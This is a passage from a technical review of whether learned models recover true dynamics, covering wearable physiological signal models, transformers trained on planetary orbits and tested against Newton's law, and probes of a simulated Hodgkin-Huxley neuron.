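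Chen, Ding and colleagues did not compare these errors with those of a simple method. Repeating the last visible beat would be a better baseline than drawing a straight line, since a one-second gap removes about a whole heartbeat. If the pulse were a perfect sine wave, always guessing its average would give an error of 0.32. Repeating the last beat would keep the error below 0.1 if the copy was early or late by less than 5% of a cycle, or 50 milliseconds at 60 beats a minute. Real pulse waves are less regular, but such a copy might still do well across short gaps when the heartbeat is steady. Chen, Ding and colleagues note that the pulse is highly periodic, so the preceding seconds may be enough to predict the next one.

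Some of the Stanford recordings show atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the heart beats irregularly, so they also provide a second test. Chen, Ding and colleagues further trained GPT-PPG to detect the condition, using eight million recordings that hospital monitors had labelled automatically, and then tested it on the Stanford data. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.48, or 0.52 if only the final classifier was trained. Chance is 0.5. Poor labels do not fully explain the failure, because an earlier model trained on the same labels did far better. When GPT-PPG was trained on labelled Stanford recordings instead, it scored 0.94.

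GPT-PPG could fill gaps in Stanford recordings without adjustment, but the detector built on it could not recognise an irregular heart rhythm in the same collection. However, across groups of recordings, the model generally did better on heart rate and atrial fibrillation where it predicted the signal well. Noise could explain this pattern, since a noisy recording is harder both to predict and to classify.

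### When a whole channel is missing

When a whole channel is missing, a model cannot fill it in by copying an earlier beat from that channel. *PhysioME* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for hospital recordings with missing channels. The researchers removed whole channels during training, and a separate decoder for each kind of signal learned to estimate the internal variables that an encoder would have computed from the missing signal, rather than the signal itself.

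The model computes the restored variables from the visible channels, so they contain no new information, but they can put that information in a form that the rest of the model uses better. When the model classified sleep stages from a single brain-wave channel, its accuracy was 76.5% with restoration and 71.6% with a plain placeholder. With all three channels, its accuracy was 78.8%.

In a second task, the model predicted whether a surgical patient's blood pressure would become dangerously low within five minutes. Its AUROC was 0.947 with arterial pressure, the electrical heart signal and the pulse all available, and 0.946 without the arterial pressure. It fell to 0.778 with the electrical signal alone and 0.799 with the pulse alone.

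A model's failure with one channel is poor evidence about what that channel contains. Lee and colleagues also trained an older model separately for each combination of channels, and it scored 0.948 from the heart's electrical signal alone. That signal therefore contained the information needed for the prediction, and PhysioME failed to extract it. PhysioME's failure doesn't show that the prediction requires the delay between the electrical signal and the arrival of the pulse, which is related to blood pressure and can be measured only with both signals.

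Other details of a missing channel may be impossible to infer from the remaining channels. In *VCR*, Weng, Luo and Shao (2026) give the example of two ten-second windows with similar movement, skin conductance and temperature but differently shaped pulse waves. They argue that a model trained to restore the whole pulse wave learns to produce plausible details that the remaining signals do not support, which they call hallucination.

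Their model splits the internal description h of each signal into two parts:

s = Ph  and  p = (I − P)h

Here P is a matrix that projects h onto a smaller space, and I is the identity matrix, so the two parts, s and p, add up to h. Training makes s, the shared part, similar across signals recorded at the same time, while p has to contain enough detail to rebuild its own signal. If one channel is missing, the model learns to restore only its s. If two or three are missing, it does not restore them at all, because even s may be impossible to infer.

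When the movement sensor was missing, VCR's average F1 score for recognising eight activities was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a version of LSM-2 trained on the same data. With every sensor working, the scores were about 0.75 and 0.71. When Weng and colleagues changed only the training target, restoring both parts of a missing channel, or neither, led to worse classifications than restoring only the shared part. This is good evidence that the choice of target affects performance on later tasks.

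The evidence that hallucination is the reason is weaker. Weng and colleagues had each model restore a missing movement signal, fed the restored signal back in, and measured how far the model's internal variables shifted from those for the true signal. The similarity was 0.73 for LSM-2 and 0.81 for VCR, but the two figures are not on a common scale because each is calculated from a different model's variables. Within LSM-2, larger shifts went with larger drops in the probability of the correct activity, but lost information would produce the same pattern as invented detail.

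In theory, a perfectly trained LSM-2 would return an over-smooth signal because it learns by reducing squared error. That signal might confuse a later classifier, but it would contain no invented detail.

VCR's approach still usefully restricts the content of a reconstruction. But this restriction is statistical, because the shared part contains anything that tends to occur together in several signals, regardless of the cause.

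### Separating the system from the recording

PULSE, a method from Chen, Xu and colleagues, is the work closest to the question about dynamics. It starts from the equations given at the beginning for a state x and a measurement y, with random noise added to both. Two recordings of the same process, such as two stretches of normal heartbeat, share the fixed properties Θ, which determine how the state evolves, but each has its own starting state and noise. A model meant to recognise the process should therefore keep Θ and discard the starting state and noise.

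To encourage this, PULSE uses one recording to rebuild another. Call them A and B:

1. One encoder reads A and estimates Θ.
2. A second encoder reads a short stretch at the start of B and estimates its starting state.
3. A decoder runs the state forward from there, using the Θ estimated from A.
4. Training reduces the squared error between the result and B.

Noise that is peculiar to A does not help with this task, because it does not occur in B.

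The theorem behind the method treats A and B as a single input with some parts hidden. It concerns the smallest set of unseen variables that explains everything the hidden and visible parts have in common. If all of B is hidden and all of A is visible, that set contains only Θ, because the recordings share nothing else. If only a stretch of B is hidden, the set also includes the states at the edges of the gap, which link the hidden values to the visible ones beside them. A model that fills such a gap therefore learns about the momentary state as well as the system.

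The theorem assumes that the two recordings are independent, that they come from exactly the same system, and that the causal diagram has no loops. It also requires every function in the model to be invertible, so no information is lost between the system and the measurements. Chen, Xu and colleagues use an earlier theoretical result to connect this shared set to what a masked autoencoder learns.

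For a partly hidden recording, the proof goes further than the main text by removing Θ from the set and leaving only the states at the edges of the gap. That step looks wrong, because Θ also governs the visible stretches away from the gap, so they carry information about how the state moves inside it. In the simple system with the coefficient 0.9, for example, the best way to fill a gap depends on that coefficient, which can't be determined from the states at the edges. The theorem still holds without this step, because the presence of the edge states is enough to show that Θ is no longer isolated.

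A shared property may also have no effect on the best reconstruction. Suppose A and B are steady oscillations with the same frequency, and each starts at a random point in its cycle. If B is completely hidden, the estimate with the lowest squared error is a flat line, whatever the frequency, so a model could produce it without learning the frequency. PULSE avoids this problem by reading B's starting state from B itself, but that violates the theorem's requirement that B be completely hidden.

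PULSE makes a larger departure by using a random excerpt of A in place of B, because nobody has marked which real recordings come from the same system. The encoder that estimates Θ therefore has access to the target and could copy parts of it. To limit copying, PULSE lets only one number in that estimate vary over time and restricts how fast it can change.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated systems, including Lorenz's convection model and a model of a nerve cell. They ran each system with five parameter settings and tested whether a linear probe could identify the setting from a short recording. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In two versions of the test, they used the true settings to choose pairs of recordings, which isolates the effect of the masking.

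| Training method | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs, one recording rebuilt from the other | 99.3% | 82.7% |
| True pairs, random parts of both hidden | 98.9% | 76.9% |
| PULSE, with excerpts in place of pairs | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| TimeMAE, a masked autoencoder | 96.3% | 66.6% |

As the theorem predicts, rebuilding one recording from the other did better than filling partial gaps. The difference was negligible without noise and grew to almost six percentage points at the strongest noise. But filling partial gaps still gave 76.9%, far above chance, so the model must have kept much information about the system. This fits a model that keeps a mixture of state and system information, and is hard to reconcile with the proof's claim that only the edge states remain.

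Identifying one of five settings is also much easier than recovering the rule that governs how the system evolves. A probe could identify the setting from the typical size or speed of the swings, which change with the parameters. A stronger test would give the model a setting it wasn't trained on and compare its rollout with the true system.

On real recordings, PULSE did best at three of four classification tasks. It detected atrial fibrillation from electrical heart signals with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the next best method. It also led in detecting stress from the pulse (64.3% against 61.4%) and classifying sleep stages (85.6% against 84.3%). At recognising activities from movement, it scored 93.3%, behind the best method's 95.4%. Its advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, PULSE reached 84.8% on atrial fibrillation, while no other method exceeded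 68%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested ordinary reconstruction by using a fixed starting point instead of random excerpts, so that the model simply reconstructed its own input. Accuracy fell by 16 points for stress and 7.7 for atrial fibrillation, but by only about one point each for sleep and movement. What a model learns can therefore depend heavily on which recording it has to reconstruct, even when the network stays almost the same.

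In another comparison, removing the one number that varies over time lowered scores by 7.6 points on average and by 12.7 for sleep stages, which is a difficulty for the theory. Few properties of the body stay fixed throughout a recording, so the distinction between the system and its momentary state depends partly on the recording's length.

### Usefulness and larger claims

Most of these tests measure whether a model remains useful when data are missing, and the evidence on that question is strong. Chen, Ding and colleagues claim little more than that, as do Weng and colleagues, but the others claim more. Lee and colleagues write that their encoder "effectively captures the temporal dynamics of physiological signals", but their evidence is that it improves classification. Chen, Xu and colleagues say that PULSE recovers information about the system's dynamics. Their simulations support this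 in a limited sense, because the model's variables distinguish different parameter settings.

Xu and colleagues say that the way LSM-2 responds to missing data reflects knowledge of physiology. Removing the night-time data lowered the score for detecting high blood pressure by 5%, while removing a daytime period lowered it by only 0.4% on average. They link this to clinical findings that night-time signals are especially informative about blood pressure. But the night period lasted twelve hours and each daytime period only four, so removing the night took away three times as much data. The model's internal variables also predict age and body mass index, with correlations of about 0.7, and both are related to high blood pressure. The model may detect the condition largely through them, without representing how the body regulates blood pressure.

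None of the five studies tests how a body responds to treatment. Beta blockers, for example, lower the heart rate that goes with a given level of exertion. If someone starts taking one and their pulse sensor then fails, a model that learned to estimate heart rate from movement in people not taking the drug will probably estimate too high. The model's excellent scores on ordinary gaps would not reveal this error. Some models of whole-body health do take drugs or diet as inputs, so they can at least produce predictions about treatment.

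Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) that the data are part of the problem. Most wearable datasets contain little or nothing about what people were doing, where they were or how they felt, so a model can learn which patterns occur but has little information about why. They conclude that such data bias models towards correlations and leave them as "passive observers" of the body.

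## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction and the law of gravity

Nobody has the exact equations of a human circulation, so there is no correct law to compare with a model of pulse signals. For planets there is one. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Several groups have used simulated orbits to study whether a model that predicts positions accurately has also learned this law.

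### An accurate predictor

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The model received past positions and predicted the next ones, either a week or six months ahead. This is like filling a gap in a record using only the measurements before it.

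The transformer worked with tokens, which are items from a fixed list, instead of numbers, so Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each was about two million kilometres wide.

In solar systems that were not in the training data, the predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² > 0.9999). Repeating the last position gave a squared error about 6,000 times larger one step ahead and about 1,000 times larger in a rollout of 100 steps.

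Repeating the last position is a weak baseline for a moving planet. A stronger baseline would fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and this baseline would be nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at a given time without calculating any force. A model could therefore also predict these positions perfectly without calculating forces.

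### The inductive bias probe

Since accuracy could not settle the question, Vafa and colleagues tested how the model adapts to new tasks. Many functions fit a small set of examples, and a learning method tends towards some of them more than others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. If a model has organised its inputs by their Newtonian state, it should tend towards functions of that state. The *inductive bias probe* tests this in five steps:

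1. Choose a law and the state it implies. For an orbit, the state is the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses, which is six numbers in a flat plane.
2. Make a small dataset in which each output depends only on the state. For orbits, each dataset had 100 examples, and the output was a random weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, which means training it further.
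4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with many datasets (100 for the orbits), and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The probe checks whether each copy makes the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and usually makes different predictions for inputs in different states. It does not score these predictions for accuracy, because the state may allow several ways to extrapolate from a few examples.

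Vafa and colleagues also tested a simpler system, in which a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves along it. The input is the list of moves, and the state is the walker's current position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same position, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike in any new task that depends on it. A transformer trained on such lists always predicted a legal next move. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

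Results from the board game Othello suggest that a model may learn which moves are legal instead of the full state. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and a model trained to predict moves gains little by distinguishing them. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not.

The Othello results also show how strict the probe is. The trained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so training had clearly taught it something useful about the board. The probe assigns each Othello board a random label, and such labels could be hard to learn even for a model that represents the individual squares well.

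Orbital states vary continuously, so the probe needs a measure of how differently the copies treat two inputs i and j:

d(i, j) = average over datasets of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²

Vafa and colleagues compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The two should have agreed if the transformer extrapolated from the Newtonian state, but they did not. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

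Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The state includes the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about it. No model could therefore extrapolate from positions exactly as the oracle did from the full state. But another transformer also did poorly in a second experiment that largely addressed this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions recorded relative to the common centre of mass, so that the two bodies' distances from that centre reveal the ratio of their masses. They also included two outputs from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which makes constants such as mass easier to infer.

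### From forces to formulas

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The model's predictions were poor, but a simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar examples did well, so the examples were enough for a method that had the state.

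For a larger test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five formulas for the force, up to a constant factor:

- [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
- cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
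- cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time. For the transformer trained on pairs of comparable bodies, it found m₁/exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance but omits the second mass.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer does not follow Newton's law. One fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and all five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set. If a short formula described those predictions, the search should have found roughly the same formula in each sample. It found different ones, which suggests that no short formula describes the predictions and that the search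 fitted random features of each sample.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values without being told that these were forces. Most of the results were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. Yet such models can state Newton's law when asked. So failing to apply a law in a gap-filling task does not show that a model has no representation of it.

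### Repairing the map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each token starts training as a random list of numbers, so the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe that estimated each coordinate from the model's list of numbers for its token had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 astronomical units, the typical error is then about 11 units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When plotted using the probe's estimates, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points.

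They then measured how the map improves with training, using a simpler system that oscillates along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for that takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise.

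The poor map is probably not the whole explanation. The original model predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have had good information about location in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could store the map in a way that a linear probe doesn't detect.

A more direct remedy is to give the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that with numeric coordinates, small errors built up quickly when the model ran on its own predictions, often sending the planet into the star or off to infinity. Tokens limit this buildup because they round each prediction to the nearest of a fixed set of positions.

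To stop errors from building up, Liu and colleagues added noise to the past positions during training. The model f then minimised

Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here rᵢ is the true position at step i, εᵢ is random Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. Only the inputs are noisy, so the model learns to predict the true next position from a slightly wrong history. During a rollout, the history is also slightly wrong because it includes the model's own earlier predictions.

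The orbits' long axes were between 1 and 4 units, and a noise level of 0.1 worked best. With the best settings for each method, ordinary coordinates with noise gave more accurate rollouts than tokens for every amount of training data. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than tokens when data were plentiful, which may explain the earlier result.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the model did not represent forces precisely when it had a long history to work from. Under Newton's laws it doesn't need one. The current position and velocity determine the rest of the orbit, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. For a short time step Δt,

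r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path using a(t), the acceleration due to gravity.

Liu and colleagues therefore varied the number of past positions the model could use. They fitted linear probes for the force and the parameters of the ellipse, which are the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is.

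| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

They call the short-history model Newtonian and the long-history model Keplerian. In models with intermediate histories, the ellipse became steadily easier to read and the force harder to read as the history grew.

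The ellipse-fitting model made better predictions, but the force could be estimated less precisely from its internal variables. Someone who judged the two models by forecast accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one as closer to the law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues attribute its better forecasts to greater robustness to noise. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each recorded position has an independent error of size δ. A velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart, the spacing in their data, then has an error of √2 δ/0.2, or about 7δ. This error pushes the forecast further off at each step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the error.

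If this explanation is right, corrupting the inputs could make a model less likely to represent the force. Two exact positions are enough to continue the orbit, but when the measurements are noisy, the best prediction uses the whole history. Training with noise may therefore favour learning the shape of the orbit over learning the local rule that produces it.

A model given 100 positions could predict better than a model given two simply because it has more information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the internal description. The probes also show only that the ellipse parameters are available inside the model, not that its forecasts depend on them. Researchers could test for that dependence by changing those internal variables and checking whether the predicted path changes to match.

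### Another correct description

Liu's essay on the same experiments, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), argues that a model that fits ellipses has a different correct theory of planetary motion, rather than a wrong one. Its slogan is "world models are not unique". People can likewise catch a ball by extending its curve through the air, without calculating any forces. The plain-language summary of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* instead describes ellipse-fitting as accurate but unfaithful to the true physical mechanism.

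For a single planet and a fixed star, mathematics favours the more generous view. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs* (2026) gives geometric proofs that Kepler's orbits and Newton's inverse-square law are equivalent. In modern notation, the argument starts from Kepler's observation that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out area at a constant rate. This means that the acceleration always points towards the star. If the path is also an ellipse with the star at one focus, the size of the acceleration must be

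a = h² / (p r²)

Here h is twice the area swept per unit of time, and p is half the width of the ellipse, measured through the star at right angles to the long axis. Kepler's third law relates the size of an orbit to its period, and it implies that h²/p is the same for every planet around a given star. In Newton's theory, this constant is G times the star's mass.

A model with the right ellipse and timing therefore has enough information to determine the acceleration at every point. It has a correct rule for how the state of an undisturbed orbit changes, so it has learned something about the dynamics. This doesn't show that it has learned the mechanism, because Newton's law also covers disturbed orbits.

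Suppose a rocket gives the planet a sudden push. Newton's law stays the same, but the new velocity puts the planet on a new ellipse. A model that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the push. Those positions are 0.2 time units apart, so they cover 20 units, or about three full orbits for a planet at distance 1. A model that uses only the last two positions would be using only points from the new orbit after two new measurements.

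A second heavy planet would cause more lasting trouble, because the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses. Liu notes that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws still apply, and suggests training on a wider variety of tasks. Neither group tested a push or a second heavy planet, and Liu and colleagues only speculate that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data.

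Their force-based model also learned less than Newton's full law. In their simulations, G times the star's mass was always 1, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The probe therefore cannot show whether the model learned how gravity depends on mass. If the star's mass doubled, a model that had learned only the dependence on position would still predict the old acceleration.

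The philosophical account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It compares a smooth curve drawn through the recorded positions of Mars in the sky with Kepler's model, which calculates those positions from a few properties of the orbits of Mars and Earth. It credits Kepler with greater understanding because his compact model accounts for the records. By this standard, fitting an ellipse to an orbit shows much more understanding than interpolating between recorded positions, even if Newton's theory provides more still.

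A later result is also closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's law of gravity. In *JEPA-Anything*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict internal descriptions of a system instead of its raw measurements. From the model's internal variables for orbits, they recovered the relationship f ∝ R^(−1.4991) between orbital frequency f and orbit size R. The exponent in Kepler's third law is −1.5.

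For circular orbits, acceleration is proportional to R f², so a frequency f proportional to R^(−1.5) implies the inverse-square law. But a person has to derive this, using the formula for acceleration in a circle. Anyone can also find the frequency directly from the recorded positions by timing an orbit, so the exponent is weak evidence that the model represents a force.

### Reading a model without changing it

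Vafa's group tested for forces by fine-tuning the model, whereas Liu's group used probes that left it unchanged. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried to recover the force in several ways. The results below are averages over 50 test sets outside the training range.

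| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The low score for the raw input shows that the force was not already easy to read from the positions. The probe worked best on the model's later layers, which fits the idea that those layers compensate for the disordered tokens at the start.

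The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, while the original training data contained many. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the model's internal variables, but mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues conclude that fitting the model to a narrow set of examples had removed information about motion.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, the original model predicted poorly, and a linear probe's estimates of the star's internal energy were off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18%, so the model had evidently learned much of the task during the test.

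These results weaken the case that the orbit model contained nothing like a force, but they do not show that it contained Newton's law. The average error of 24.5% is large for a model that had learned an exact law. For the real solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the estimated forces on Uranus were off by about 70%. The probe also appears to have been trained on systems with many star masses, so some of its advantage over fine-tuning may come from better examples.

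The formulas are less convincing than the correlation. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's estimates, they selected the formula 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses, but this formula's 1/r² term contains neither. The simplest candidate was 1/(1/r + 1.16), under which the force grows with distance.

Even a nearly perfect probe could not show whether a model calculates forces or continues ellipses. In Liu's simulations, the planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so either kind of model has the information needed for both. A linear probe measures how directly the model represents a quantity, not whether the model uses it. The scores are also hard to compare because forces in those simulations range from about 0.08 to 100, so the R² for force depends heavily on the few moments when a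 planet passes close to its star. A more demanding test, which Zang and colleagues used for a simulated nerve cell, would check whether the quantities read from the model also change over time as the true equations require.

Researchers can also train a model on the physics directly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) adds energy, angular momentum and force to the training targets of a next-token orbit model. It also adds a component whose output rotates whenever the whole solar system is rotated. These changes may well be useful, but if the model then produces correct forces, that is probably because it was trained on them. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues discuss, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Their result shows that orbital data and the laws of motion can be enough to find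 the law of gravity, but not that a model will find it just by learning to predict where the planets go next.

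## A simulated nerve cell: hidden states and their equations

Zang and colleagues went further than the force probes for orbits. Using a simulated nerve cell, they also checked how the quantities read from a model change over time. They simulated the equations from *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952), which describes the squid's giant nerve fibre. These equations include quantities that no electrode records, so the researchers could withhold them during training and compare them with the model's internal variables afterwards.

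### Voltage, currents and gates

The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 65 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. Charged atoms cross the membrane through protein pores called channels. Izhikevich (2007) explains in *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* how gates in these channels open and close as the voltage changes. The resulting currents change the voltage, and this feedback produces the brief voltage spikes that nerve cells use as signals.

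The Hodgkin–Huxley model has three gate variables, each between 0 and 1:

- m is the share of sodium activation gates that are open;
- h is the share of sodium inactivation gates that are open;
- n is the share of potassium gates that are open.

A sodium channel conducts when three m gates and one h gate are open together, so the share of conducting channels is m³h. A potassium channel needs four open n gates, which gives n⁴. With the standard constants, the voltage V follows

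C dV/dt = I − 120 m³h (V − 50) − 36 n⁴ (V + 77) − 0.3 (V + 54.4)

Here I is the current that an experimenter injects and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. Each gate variable x, whether n, m or h, follows

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

At a fixed voltage, the gate variable moves towards the target x∞(V) and covers 63% of the remaining distance in each time constant τ(V). With the rate functions that Izhikevich lists, the time constants at rest are about 0.24 milliseconds (ms) for m, 5.5 ms for n and 8.5 ms for h. A spike depends on these differences in speed. When the voltage rises, the m gates open almost at once, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. The h gates close and the n gates open more slowly, and both changes bring the voltage back down.

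Experimenters can control the cell in two ways. In *current clamp*, they choose the injected current and record the voltage. In *voltage clamp*, they intervene on the voltage by holding it where they choose, and record the current needed to do so.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to voltage-clamp records, then used them without further adjustment to calculate how the fibre would behave with its voltage free to change. The calculated spike had roughly the right shape, height and speed. Because the conditions were so different from those used for fitting, this result is much stronger evidence that the equations describe the fibre's dynamics than a close fit to the original records.

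Even so, they wrote that this success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, since equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. They had already been misled by an earlier theory, which assumed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier. It gave about the right sodium current 0.2 ms after a sudden change in voltage. But once they knew how slowly the sodium current rises, the theory also required a large outward current before that rise, and their recordings showed none.

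Hodgkin and Huxley chose some features of the final equations for convenience. A fifth or sixth power of n might have matched the delay in the potassium current better than the fourth, but they did not think the improvement was worth the complication. They also considered describing the sodium channels with one variable and a more complicated equation, but chose two variables because these were easier to fit. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, calls their description purely mathematical, without assuming any particular structure in the membrane.

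A simulated cell follows its equations by construction, so Zang and colleagues did not need to settle what the gates correspond to in a squid before asking whether a model had recovered the gates and their dynamics.

### Training without the gates

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings and used 2,080 of them for training. The commands included steps of current, oscillating currents of rising frequency and several sequences of voltage steps. Each model received 15 ms of past current and voltage and the command for the next 20 ms, then predicted the cell's response over those 20 ms in a rollout.

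The choice of voltage commands affects what a model can learn. Under ordinary voltage steps, some combinations of the trained models' internal variables had little effect on the predicted current, so the recordings contained little information about them. Using only current and voltage, Zang and colleagues searched 60 other commands for ones that made the predictions more sensitive to these combinations, and added three to the data.

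The main model has between one and six internal variables, written together as z. Each relaxes towards a target, and both the target and the rate depend on voltage. Products of powers of these variables determine the current. Training sets the targets, rates and powers. The true equations have the same general form, which gives this model a large advantage. With three internal variables, it could in principle reproduce n, m and h almost exactly.

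The researchers chose and froze each model without using the gates, and then ran four tests:

1. Does the model predict the cell's response?
2. Can a probe read n, m and h from the model's internal variables and the voltage?
3. Does the same probe work under kinds of command that were absent from training?
4. Do the gate values read in this way change at the rates that the true equations give?

### Predicting the response and reading the gates

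The model needed at least three internal variables to give consistent prediction errors across training runs. With three, the typical error in voltage clamp was 0.15 times the normal spread of the responses. In current clamp it was 0.76 times the spread, and the model predicted the exact number of spikes in only 32% of test windows. With six variables, it did so in 52%. The voltage-clamp predictions are therefore a better case for asking whether accuracy implies that a model has learned the dynamics.

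On familiar kinds of command, a probe read the gates from the three-variable model with an average R² of 0.995. In a matched run, a model with two internal variables reached 0.983, and one with only one reached 0.937. The gates do not vary independently under these commands, so a probe can use the regular relationships between them. If the gates did vary independently, one internal variable and a voltage could not determine all three.

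Those relationships change under new commands. Zang and colleagues tested the probes on ramps of current, sums of five sine waves, ramps of voltage and a new sequence of voltage levels. R² fell to 0.38 for the three-variable model. The five-variable model scored 0.81 and the six-variable model 0.84, although most of the variation in both still lay along three directions. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model without built-in equations for gates, had the highest score, 0.92. A history of current and voltage therefore contains much transferable information about the gates, as theorems related to Takens's would suggest.

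The models coped fairly well with a corrupted history. When Zang and colleagues added 40% noise and kept only about 15 of the history's 750 readings, the three-variable model's prediction error rose from 0.44 to 0.52. In a related set of models, the average R² for reading gates under new commands fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The test of the models' dynamics gave a very different result.

### From gate values to gate velocities

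Let r be the probe, so that x̂ = r(z, V) is the gate value it reads from the model. If the model's internal variables change, so does the reading. The chain rule gives its velocity:

dx̂/dt = (∂r/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂r/∂V)(dV/dt)

The model's own equations give dz/dt, and the probe's slopes convert this into a rate of change for each gate. In voltage clamp, the last term is zero whenever the command voltage is constant.

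Zang and colleagues compared this velocity with the true one, f(x, V) = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V). The difference has two parts:

dx̂/dt − f(x, V) = [dx̂/dt − f(x̂, V)] − (x̂ − x)/τ(V)

The part in square brackets is the *law mismatch*, the difference between the implied velocity and the velocity the true equation gives at the gate value read from the model. The other part is the *amplified reading error*. It comes from the gate equation, in which raising x by a small amount lowers the velocity by that amount divided by τ.

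Dividing by τ makes the calculated rate of change much more sensitive to reading errors for fast gates. If a probe reads a gate 0.02 too high in a resting cell, the resulting error in the gate's rate of change is about 0.0024 per millisecond for h and 0.084 per millisecond for m, which is 36 times as large. The time constant of m can be much shorter at other voltages, which would increase the error further.

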